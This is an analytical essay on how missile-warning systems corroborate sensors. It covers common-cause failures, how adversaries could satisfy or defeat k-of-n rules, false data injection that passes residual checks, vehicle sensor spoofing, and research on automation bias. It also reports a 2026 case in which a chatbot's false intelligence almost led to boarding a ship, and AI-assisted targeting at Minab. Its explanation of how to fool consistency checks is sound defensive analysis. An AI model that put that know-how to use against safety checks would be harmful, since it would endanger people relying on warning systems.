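On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area, received the alert, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). USGS quickly canceled the alert. Robert de Groot, who leads the ShakeAlert operations team, told KQED that the system had sometimes alerted too many people before, but had never sent a completely false alert because of a problem in the field.

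The four-station rule had not failed to operate. In USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the agency explains that five stations appeared to have detected the earthquake:

- Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centers.
- One had a broken seismometer.
- One, in a city, picked up local noise.

The software counted five votes, but they came from only three separate faults. One of these, a communications problem, was a common-cause failure that produced three of the votes. If the software had counted stations on the same faulty link as one vote, the total would have been three, and a rule requiring four votes would have blocked the alert.

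Counting that way all the time would delay or block alerts for real earthquakes in a region where most stations share a link. A timing check might delay or block fewer of them. A real wave reaches stations 20 kilometers apart at times that differ by up to three seconds, in an order that fits a single starting point, while a communications fault can affect all the stations at once. ShakeAlert already had safeguards against false signals, but USGS admits they were insufficient. The agency plans to change how the software recognizes false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

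### Which lessons apply to attack warning

The mistakes in these checks could all occur in missile warning. Software that compared two infrared satellites and one radar with their shared average would reject the radar first whenever the satellites made the same mistake, just as the Airbus computers rejected the working vane. A rule that treated extreme radar readings as invalid could suppress warnings during the heaviest attack. If a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere blinds a radar, the screen should show that the radar is blinded rather than show an empty sky. Reports that reach a command center through the same link should count as one source until other evidence supports them.

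The conditions in which engineers found and fixed these mistakes are much harder to reproduce.

| Condition | Reactors | Airliners | Earthquake alerts | Strategic attack warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real events that test the checks | Dozens of US trips a year | Millions of flight hours a year | Many small earthquakes a year | No nuclear missile attack so far |
| Opponents trying to defeat them | Rare | Rare, except for GPS interference near war zones | Almost none | Expected |
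| Fallback when sensors disagree | Shut down and keep cooling | Switch off the function and fly by hand | Wait for more stations, or warn people anyway | Wait, if leaders and forces can survive |

Airlines' biggest advantage is frequent feedback. The flaw in the spike filter appeared after the fleet of A330s and A340s had flown about 28 million hours. A single warning network running continuously would take about 3,200 years to accumulate as many hours. Missile warning gets some feedback, since satellites and radars observe real rocket launches and many false tracks. Engineers can use these to test whether the software detects a rocket, but not whether it recognizes an attack.

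Civilian systems also have more fallbacks, though some are less reliable than they seem. Handing control to the pilots is safe when they understand the situation, as the crew over Spain eventually did with help from the ground. On Air France 447, the autopilot handed over correctly, but the crew lost control of the aircraft and it crashed in less than five minutes. A warning system that abstains and passes the case to an officer relies on the same kind of fallback and leaves a similar amount of time. Theater warning is closer to earthquake alerts, because a false alarm does less harm. Waiting is a safe default for a government only if it can still retaliate afterward.

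Civilian accident rates also apply only when nobody is trying to cause an accident. Spikes 1.2 seconds apart were extremely rare because they depended on an unusual fault, but an enemy who knew about the filter and had access to the data could have timed them deliberately. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install their own code. The controllers had redundant processors that checked one another, and when the processors' code did not match, they shut the plant down. The check worked against an intelligent opponent, but the plant also had a safe state to fall back on.

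## Can an adversary deceive several sensors at once?

An enemy who knows a corroboration rule can try to satisfy it on purpose, while an accident can satisfy it only by chance. The Department of Defense describes the American rule in a public handbook, and an enemy without the handbook could guess the rule from the kinds of sensors the United States has built.

An adversary might want to make a false attack look confirmed, to make a real attack look unconfirmed, or to cause so many false alarms that officers discount every warning. A rule that protects well against one of these may make another easier.

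### What each aim requires

Suppose a system confirms an attack when at least *k* of its *n* sensors report it. An enemy must produce false reports from *k* sensors to make the system confirm a fake attack. Preventing it from confirming a real one requires silencing *n* − *k* + 1 sensors, which leaves only *k* − 1 to report the attack.

| Rule | Sensors to corrupt to fake a confirmed attack | Sensors to silence to keep a real attack unconfirmed |
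|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two | 1 | 2 |
| Two out of two | 2 | 1 |
| Two out of three | 2 | 2 |

The number of sensors an enemy must defeat to fake an attack and the number it must defeat to hide one always add up to *n* + 1. With a fixed number of sensors, a rule that makes faking an attack harder therefore makes hiding one easier. Dual phenomenology is a two-out-of-two rule, so it protects much better against a faked attack than against a hidden one. An enemy who blinds the radar can leave a real attack unconfirmed without interfering with the satellites, and one who keeps the attack below a known size threshold may not need to interfere with any sensor.

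Causing repeated false alarms is even easier, because a false report from one sensor is enough to make officers hold a conference, even if it doesn't satisfy the rule. On the crisis day in the earlier example, an alarm was about 78% likely to be real. If an enemy causes one false alarm a day, the figure falls to about 1%. The enemy wants officers to reason correctly from this recent record and dismiss a real warning.

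Keeping separate records for each type of alarm is a partial remedy. If all the false alarms come from one radar and look alike, officers have reason to discount similar reports from that radar but not reports from satellites.

If a warning system's software excludes unreliable sensors, an enemy has another way to disrupt it. Airbus's rule, which rejects a data unit for the rest of the flight if its readings oscillate, makes sense on an airliner. In a warning system, a similar rule would let an enemy get a working radar excluded by briefly making its data look erratic.

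### False data that pass the error check

The clearest theory of this kind of deception comes from research on power grids. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) extends a result the three first published in 2009. A grid's control center estimates the condition of the whole network from many meter readings. Its software then calculates what each meter should read if the estimate is right and subtracts that from the actual reading. The differences are called residuals, and large ones suggest that some of the data are bad.

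In the linear version of the problem, the readings *z* depend on the true state *x* through a matrix *H*, which describes the grid's layout, plus some measurement error. The software calculates an estimate *x̂* and raises an alarm if the overall size of *z* − *Hx̂* exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker can add false data equal to *Hc*, for any *c*, without changing the residuals. The estimate moves by exactly *c*, so the two changes cancel:

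(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The simplest example has two equally accurate meters measuring the same power flow, with the estimate as their average.

| Readings | Meter A | Meter B | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 102 | 101 | −1 and +1 |
| Attacker adds 50 to A only | 150 | 102 | 126 | +24 and −24 |
| Attacker adds 50 to both | 150 | 152 | 151 | −1 and +1 |

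Changing one meter's reading produces large residuals, but shifting both readings by the same amount leaves the residuals unchanged. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would also reject the correct readings. The check tests only whether the readings agree with each other and with the model of the grid.

An attacker may need to change only a few meters. In a simulated network of 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that changing ten was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one part of the estimate. They also proved that an attack is always possible if the attacker controls more meters than the grid has spare readings, which are those beyond the minimum needed to work out its state. The two-meter example has one spare reading, so an attacker who controls both meters can always succeed.

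Such an attack is hard to carry out in practice. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns. Power companies normally keep this information in their control centers. Many of the meters are physically protected, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The proof also uses a linear approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids.

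Missile warning software makes a similar check when it compares a radar track with the one predicted from a satellite's report. But an adversary who calculated both sets of data from one imaginary missile would give them the same launch point, time and heading, so they would match however strict the comparison was.

### How many corrupted sensors can a system tolerate?

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that if an attacker may have corrupted any *s* of a system's sensors, no software can work out the system's true state unless the sensors would still provide enough information after any 2*s* of them were removed. Recovery is therefore impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupt. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the same condition for exact recovery when the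 sensors have no ordinary measurement errors.

The number is 2*s* because the software has to rule out every other explanation of the data. Suppose two of four sensors report a missile and the other two report an empty sky. An attacker who faked a missile on the first pair would produce the same data as one who hid a real missile from the second pair, so no algorithm can tell from the data which happened. With five sensors and at most two corrupted, the majority must be right.

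If every sensor can observe the missile on its own, one uncorrupted sensor is enough to reveal that something is wrong, because its reading will conflict with those of all the corrupted ones.

| Number of sensors | Corrupted sensors that one honest sensor can still contradict | Corrupted sensors the software can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

When two sensors disagree, their reports alone don't show which one is wrong. If the satellite reports a launch and the radar does not, an enemy may have faked the satellite's report or suppressed the radar's. Under a two-out-of-two rule, officers always treat such an attack as unconfirmed, accepting a greater risk of missing a real attack to reduce the risk of acting on a false one. To find out which sensor is wrong, they need other evidence, such as a recent test of the radar or knowledge that one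 sensor is much harder to corrupt.

The limits apply to whatever an attacker can corrupt separately, which may not be individual sensors. If ten sensors send their data through one computer, an attacker who controls the computer can corrupt the data from all ten. Software also has to tolerate small disagreements caused by measurement error, and Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide additional false data within that tolerance.

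### What experiments on vehicles have found

Researchers cannot attack a real missile-warning system, but they can test the sensors and software of self-driving vehicles. These vehicles commonly combine cameras, radar, laser-based lidar, satellite navigation and motion sensors.

Combining sensors makes attacks harder. In an example from *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), an attacker removes an object from the lidar data, but the camera still detects it. Attackers also struggle to control an error precisely and to sustain it. However, of 59 attacks on object detection or navigation in the survey, researchers had tested only four against systems that combine sensors.

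A second survey, also titled *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), covered 48 studies. Seven dealt with fused systems, and only a few of those corrupted several sensors together. Of the 48, 15 included real-world tests. Khan and colleagues criticize researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor and then recommend fusion as the solution without testing it. With so few tests, there is also little evidence about how often a coordinated attack would work on the road.

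Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested whether matching false data from two sensors could make detection software accept an object that wasn't there. They inserted false cars and pedestrians into recorded road scenes, placing each one at the same position in the camera image and the lidar data. The software accepted 342 of the 400 false objects (85.5%), including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians. However, its average confidence in the accepted pedestrians was 0.56, close to the cutoff of 0.5.

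Khan and Hasan edited the data directly instead of deceiving a working camera and lidar, so this experiment tested the software and not the sensors. The 85.5% is good evidence that the software accepts matching false data, but they reported no comparison in which only one sensor's data were false, so it is unclear how much the match contributed.

The opposite deception is hiding a real object. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a 3D-printed object designed so that the software would not detect it from either sensor's data. The paper challenges the assumption that an attacker cannot affect all the sensors at once. The object affected both without any false signals because both were observing the same shape.

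Navigation experiments show how a single false source can take over a system that fuses data from several sensors. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) carried out the first study of whether false satellite-navigation signals could defeat the fused positioning of self-driving cars, and found that they could under some conditions. The software came to give the false satellite positions so much weight that its anomaly rejection, which was meant to remove false data, rejected the correct lidar positions as outliers.

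Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe a later attack that succeeded more often in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025). They found that a car's fused positioning is more vulnerable when the car is accelerating or cruising at high speed. By taking the car's motion into account, they raised the success rate from 59.5% to 82% for attacks meant to take the car off the road, and from 45.5% to 73.5% for attacks meant to put it in the wrong lane. A designer who tested the software only at a steady, moderate speed would have underestimated the danger.

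### Checks that caught the false positions

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) added a check using the car's camera. The camera detects the lane markings, and software uses them to measure the car's distance from the center of the lane. It then compares this with the distance calculated from the fused position. Small differences are normal, but if they accumulate beyond a threshold, the software treats them as an attack and stops the car in its lane.

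The team tested the check on 562 attack examples built from recorded drives. Without it, the attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time. The check detected all 562 with no false alarms, and the car had drifted less than half a meter on average at the time of detection. The team also demonstrated the check on a full-size vehicle.

Another check, which compared the car's reported position with a model of how the car should move, performed only slightly better than guessing. The team suspected that ordinary driving varies too much for such a model to detect a dangerous drift of one or two meters. The lane check did better because it directly measured what the attacker needed to falsify.

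The lane check doesn't work where there are no lane markings, although fewer than 1% of the successful attacks in earlier data happened on such roads. An attacker could also try to deceive the camera, so while the car is stopping, the software gives less weight to whichever source has shown the larger drift from the center of the lane.

In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) used an AI model that processes images and text to work out from a car's camera and motion sensors whether it is turning, stopping or continuing. Software then compares this with the movement implied by satellite navigation. The researchers added simulated false positions to data from real drives in Alabama. After training for the task, the model scored 94% to 95% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false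 alarms, compared with 23% to 32% for models without that training.

The detector caught every false turn and every case in which a stopped car appeared to move. It caught 88% to 93% of cases in which the reported position stayed still while the car drove on. Aldeen and colleagues excluded attacks that keep the satellite, camera and motion data consistent with one another, the kind that Liu's proof suggests a consistency check would miss.

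### How hard would it be to fake a nuclear attack?

Imitating both a rocket plume and a radar track would be physically difficult. The false plume would have to be about as bright as a rocket motor and climb and accelerate like a rocket, possibly for several minutes. A false radar track would then have to appear at the place and time expected from the plume and follow a ballistic path. To fake an attack large enough to seem plausible, an adversary would need many such pairs.

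A real rocket meets all these conditions, as the Norwegian launch of 1995 showed for radar. But a rocket reveals where it came from. A government that launched one to imitate an attack would invite retaliation for no obvious gain. Someone who wanted to start a war between two other countries would have a motive, but would have to make the launch appear to come from one of them.

An adversary who corrupts the computers that process the sensor data doesn't need to produce heat or a radar echo, only data in the right format. In 1979, such data entered NORAD's computer by accident, from a test scenario.

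Deliberate corruption weakens the evidence from two sensors in the same way as an accidental common-cause failure does. In the earlier peacetime example, an intruder who injected a matching pair of false reports once in 100 years would cut the chance that a double report is real from 91% to about 9%. But nobody can estimate the rate of such attacks from past accidents, because an intruder chooses when to act and might well choose a crisis.

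The public evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others.

| Part of the argument | Public evidence | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy could imitate both a plume and a radar track | No publicly known case | Whether any country has the means |
| False data in shared computers could look like an attack | It happened by accident in 1979 and 1980 | Whether an intruder could do it deliberately today |
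| Officers could compare the display with direct sensor data | They did so in 1979 and 1980, though not every radar had a direct link | How separate today's data paths are |
| New software could create more shared points of failure | The Pentagon is seeking fusion software for missile threats | Whether nuclear warning will use it, and how well it will be protected |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that governments have only a limited understanding of the last problem. It argues that AI used for intelligence analysis and decision support could affect how leaders interpret warnings, even if no AI controls a weapon. It recommends regular independent reviews of nuclear systems and the systems that support them. Such a review could look for places where satellite and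 radar data pass through the same software, which outsiders have no way to check for.

Hiding a real attack is probably a more realistic aim for a nuclear-armed enemy than faking one. The enemy would have an obvious motive and would have to disable only one kind of sensor. But the loss of a radar during a crisis would itself alarm people, and the satellites would still detect the launches. Officers would have a warning that radar had not confirmed, and good reason to suspect that the enemy had disabled the radar.

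### Defenses and what they leave open

When two sensors work on different physical principles, an enemy who wants to fake an attack must deceive each one separately and make the false readings match. This is a strong defense against deception from outside, but it does not protect against someone who can alter both sets of data in a shared computer.

Separate data paths deal with that weakness. Liu and colleagues cite later research on the minimum number of meters that a grid operator must protect to stop false-data attacks. In the two-meter example, protecting one meter is enough, because the attacker can no longer shift both. A warning system could likewise keep a simple, well-protected link from each kind of sensor to the command posts that bypasses the fusion software. The links would help only if a person or a separate program compared their data with the fused result.

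Authentication protects data on their way from the sensor. A digital signature lets a command post check which sensor sent a report and whether anyone has changed it since. If the displays of 1979 had accepted only data signed by a satellite or radar, they would have rejected the test scenario, provided that the test equipment couldn't produce those signatures. But a radar that receives a false echo will sign its report like any other, so a valid signature doesn't show that the missile exists.

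New protections can also be slow to reach the equipment that needs them. According to Aldeen and colleagues, Europe's Galileo satellites already send authenticated navigation signals, but most self-driving vehicles have older receivers that cannot check them.

Active probing tests a sensor's surroundings with a signal the enemy cannot predict. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe lidars that randomly vary the timing of their pulses and radars that randomly vary their frequencies. A real object returns whatever signal the sensor sent, while a false echo prepared in advance will probably not match. However, researchers have found attacks on newer lidars as well. Active probing also cannot protect an infrared satellite, because the satellite only receives heat and sends out no signal.

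People can also check the data path. When NORAD's officers asked a sensor site whether its own display showed a launch, they used a route that the faulty data had not taken. Software could send such queries automatically, but the answers would have to return by a separate path.

Physical consistency checks are more promising for missiles than for cars, because gravity determines most of a missile's path, while a driver can turn at any moment. Software can test whether an object accelerates like a rocket, changes brightness as expected, and follows a path that fits its speed. An enemy with a good simulator could produce false data that passes all of these tests, so the most useful checks depend on details that change often and that outsiders are unlikely to know, such as a sensor's current calibration. Keeping these details secret is more useful than hiding an attack-size threshold, because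 the enemy has to match many changing values instead of staying below one number.

A warning system that detects deception still has to respond to it, and it has no safe fallback like a self-driving car's option of stopping in its lane. If the system dismissed every warning that showed signs of tampering, an enemy could hide a real attack by tampering conspicuously with the data just beforehand. A better response would be to stop counting the affected data as evidence for or against an attack and to tell commanders at once, since the tampering might be the first sign of one.

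## Do automatic checks strengthen an operator's doubt or replace it?

An officer still has to decide whether to believe the result of a corroboration rule. The rule might strengthen the officer's doubt, since "radar has not confirmed" on a screen is evidence against the alarm, and a written rule gives a junior officer the authority to refuse a warning when everyone around wants to act. But the officer might also rely too much on the software, and may stop looking for contrary evidence once a message is marked "confirmed," or not look at all if no message arrives. Psychologists call this overreliance automation bias and have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits.

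### Missing what the computer misses

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's job, following a moving target with a joystick, watching gauges and pressing a button at points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

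There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Share missed of the six events that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Share followed of the six wrong instructions | 65% | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83 | 72 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89 | 84 |

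People make an error of omission when they miss an event because the computer is silent, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from it. All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six. Yet on average they underestimated its reliability. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

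The students with the aid still did better overall because the aid was usually right. That is a good reason to install one in a cockpit, where most of the work is routine, but a weaker reason in missile warning, where the main job is to detect a rare event.

Professionals made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which pilots received a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could show a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough evidence to do so. In a separate study, 75% of crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using paper.

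Skitka also tested some remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second person, telling people that they must verify every instruction, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no measurable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions that people followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6. None of the remedies reduced errors of omission. In a later experiment, the same three researchers found fewer errors of both kinds among students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

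These results give little reason to expect that a label or a second operator will fix a warning display. People may follow a wrong instruction because they didn't check the other instruments, because they checked and decided that the computer knew better, or because they looked without taking in what they saw. Putting more evidence on the screen helps mainly with the first problem.

### Answering alarms and trusting silence

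Researchers on alarms separate compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, and missed events mainly weaken reliance. A corroboration rule cuts false alarms, so the officer should pay more attention to each remaining alarm. But the rule also withholds some warnings, so the officer should trust silence less than before, and will see no reminder of this on a quiet screen.

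Operators who hear many false alarms trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the "cry wolf" effect.

In 1995 James Bliss and two colleagues found that about nine people in ten responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. This is a poor strategy. If 25% of alarms are real, a person who responds to a random 25% of them is right 62.5% of the time, while one who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. The random responder also misses three-quarters of the real events. If a missile alarm had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real, people with this habit would ignore nearly every attack. NORAD's officers did not behave this way between 1977 and 1983, when they held 999 conferences on possible threats. A conference took little effort, so they could respond to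 alarms that they expected to be false.

The effect varies between studies and is not always harmful. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable, although some earlier studies had found that people used reliable warnings more. The paper also cites a study in which false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. With very reliable alarms, the risk is that people rely on them too much. Alberdi et al. (2009) analyzed how alerting tools lead people to miss things, using the example of cancer screening, where a reader may overlook a tumor the software has not marked.

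An alarm can also show how likely it is to be true. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and two colleagues tested such "likelihood alarms" on people busy with a tracking task, using colors or synthetic speech to tell them how probable a signal was. People used the information in their decisions and divided their attention between the tasks better. This lends some support to NORAD's practice of reporting high or low confidence. But graded alarms help only if the grades are accurate, as Petrov recognized when he distrusted the Soviet computer's highest rating.

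### When the automation fails

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments on what happens as machines take over more of a task. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned, but when it failed, they recovered less well and knew less about what was going on. The harm was most likely when the machine went beyond analyzing information to choosing what to do.

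In a warning center, software that matches a radar track with a satellite report is analyzing information. Software that recommends alerting the bombers is choosing an action. On this evidence, the second kind is more likely to leave officers unprepared when it is wrong. A message marked "confirmed" falls between the two because it describes the data but also signals that it is time to act.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study real settings and build on what they find there. The objection is fair because a missile-warning center has trained crews, several command posts and telephone links that a laboratory task leaves out. In 1979 and 1980, officers did notice within minutes that the display was wrong.

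A check can be worth having even if it makes officers less vigilant. Suppose officers without a check would believe 10% of false alarms. With a check that blocks 95% of false alarms, they trust it so much that they believe half of those that get through. They then believe 2.5% of all false alarms, a quarter of the earlier share. If the check blocked only half of the false alarms and officers still believed half of the rest, they would believe 25%, which is worse than having no check.

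The most dangerous automatic check is a weak one whose name makes it sound reliable. The officer sees the word "confirmed" whether the satellite and radar data came through separate systems or the same faulty computer.

### Advice from AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

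Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. Each person had seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds, participants then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

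How often people switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The rate was 20% among people with the least, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, though, because some people who switched were correcting a mistake. People who had done well in practice rounds switched less, and most people switched more when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively.

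*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same test on 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjustment for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates were that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested, but the description hardly affected civilians.

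This is encouraging evidence that trained people can trust a machine about as much as they should, but training may not be the reason. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose a military academy may differ from civilians in other ways. The cadets were also students with no command experience. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, which Skitka's training had failed to reduce.

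Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust algorithms more than they overtrust them. That conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of rounds, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice in total, close to the 516 analyzed. A cadet who was already right had no reason to switch, so counting an unchanged answer as rejection would greatly exaggerate distrust.

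### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air and missile defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, first a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated decision aid made an error, and established practice favored the automatic settings. In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system but had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably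 have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The battery had a second check, but it did not help. Military aircraft carry a transponder that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal, and the battery received no valid answer from the Tornado. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy if transponders sometimes fail, and according to the inquiry, the Tornado's probably had. But to the crew, the missing reply could seem to confirm the radar's classification. Treating it as confirmation is the same mistake as reading a blinded radar's empty screen as an empty sky, except that here the mistake favored shooting.

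These crews had the formal authority to refuse, but they lacked time, other evidence and training that treated refusal as a normal part of the job. A missile-warning officer would have only a little more time than a Patriot crew.

People can also make mistakes by overriding a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training that taught operators only to distrust computers would make that error more likely.

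### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Citing four anonymous sources, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in September that the claim was false, in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

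According to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military.

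Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and one of them and a third source said military planes were already in the air, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials looked into the report's origins only just before the operation was due to begin, and then cancelled the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war," but that is the source's own judgment of how China would have reacted.

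CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination was not given. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, points out that nobody has explained exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the error. How they found it matters most here, because it would show whether a routine check worked or somebody happened to be suspicious.

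Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that a person was in charge at every step. The familiar format probably made the others less suspicious, because it looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. The chatbot had also merged two kinds of intelligence into one conclusion, so a reader could not easily tell whether either kind supported it alone. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating there were always officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

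The incident did not involve missile warning, and a ship is slow enough that a late check can still stop the operation. But warning officers and presidents also read intelligence reports, which could change how they interpret an alarm. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI anywhere in this wider network could give leaders false confidence in what they know.

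### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Keating puts the number of deaths at more than 150, mostly children. In the first 24 hours, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds, with the help of Maven, Palantir's command-and-control system, which uses AI to help select targets. Planners had prepared many of the targets before the war.

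The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation involving a building once classified as part of a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

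The cause is disputed. Military Times reports that preliminary findings pointed to outdated intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that it was still unclear whether a person had verified the target. American doctrine includes target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder could not establish whether anyone had done it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the project that became Maven, said there was no excuse for a command not verifying its intelligence. Keating suggests that overreliance on AI may also have contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

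Palantir has nevertheless changed Maven. Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that upgrades are meant to make the system review its underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. This is an attempt to automate a check that people are supposed to make, and its value depends on what the software rereads. If it rereads the database that still lists a naval facility, it will get the same answer. It could have caught the error by finding the analyst's note or detecting that the entry was years old. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. That would be an independent check, because Google did not copy its map from the target database.

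The upgrade could also make people less careful. A commander who knows that Maven has reviewed the intelligence twice may see less reason to ask for vetting. No public evidence shows whether this has happened.

### Four ways to show a result

Designers can influence how much an officer relies on a check by choosing what appears on the screen, and when.

| Display | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|
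| One verdict or instruction | Good evidence that it helps when right and misleads when wrong |
| A separate verdict from each sensor | Little direct evidence, but it helped officers in 1979 and 1980 |
| Stated reasons for doubt | Mixed, and it depends on how the reasons are presented |
| The operator judges first | Some direct evidence that it reduces overreliance |

An aid that recommends an answer can change people's decisions without changing their overall accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared such an aid with one that presented evidence on the possible answers and left the choice to the user. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations made them more willing to say yes. People who knew more about the task were better at telling the answers apart, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they required. Suppose a person watching for a signal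 wrongly reports one in 16% of the cases without it and misses 16% of real ones. If the person starts accepting weaker evidence, false reports might rise to 31% and misses fall to 7%. The person's ability to tell signal from noise is the same, and if both cases are equally common, the overall error rate rises only from 16% to 19%. In nuclear warning, where false alarms vastly outnumber attacks, this shift would nearly double the number of false alarms that people believe.

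Showing each sensor's result separately lets operators see when sensors disagree, as direct sensor data did for the officers in 1979. Skitka's experiment suggests that this is not enough, since her students had accurate gauges on the same screen and still followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Placing "satellite: yes" next to "radar: no," in the same size and format, might work better than expecting operators to notice the contradiction on a gauge, but that is a guess until someone tests it with warning crews.

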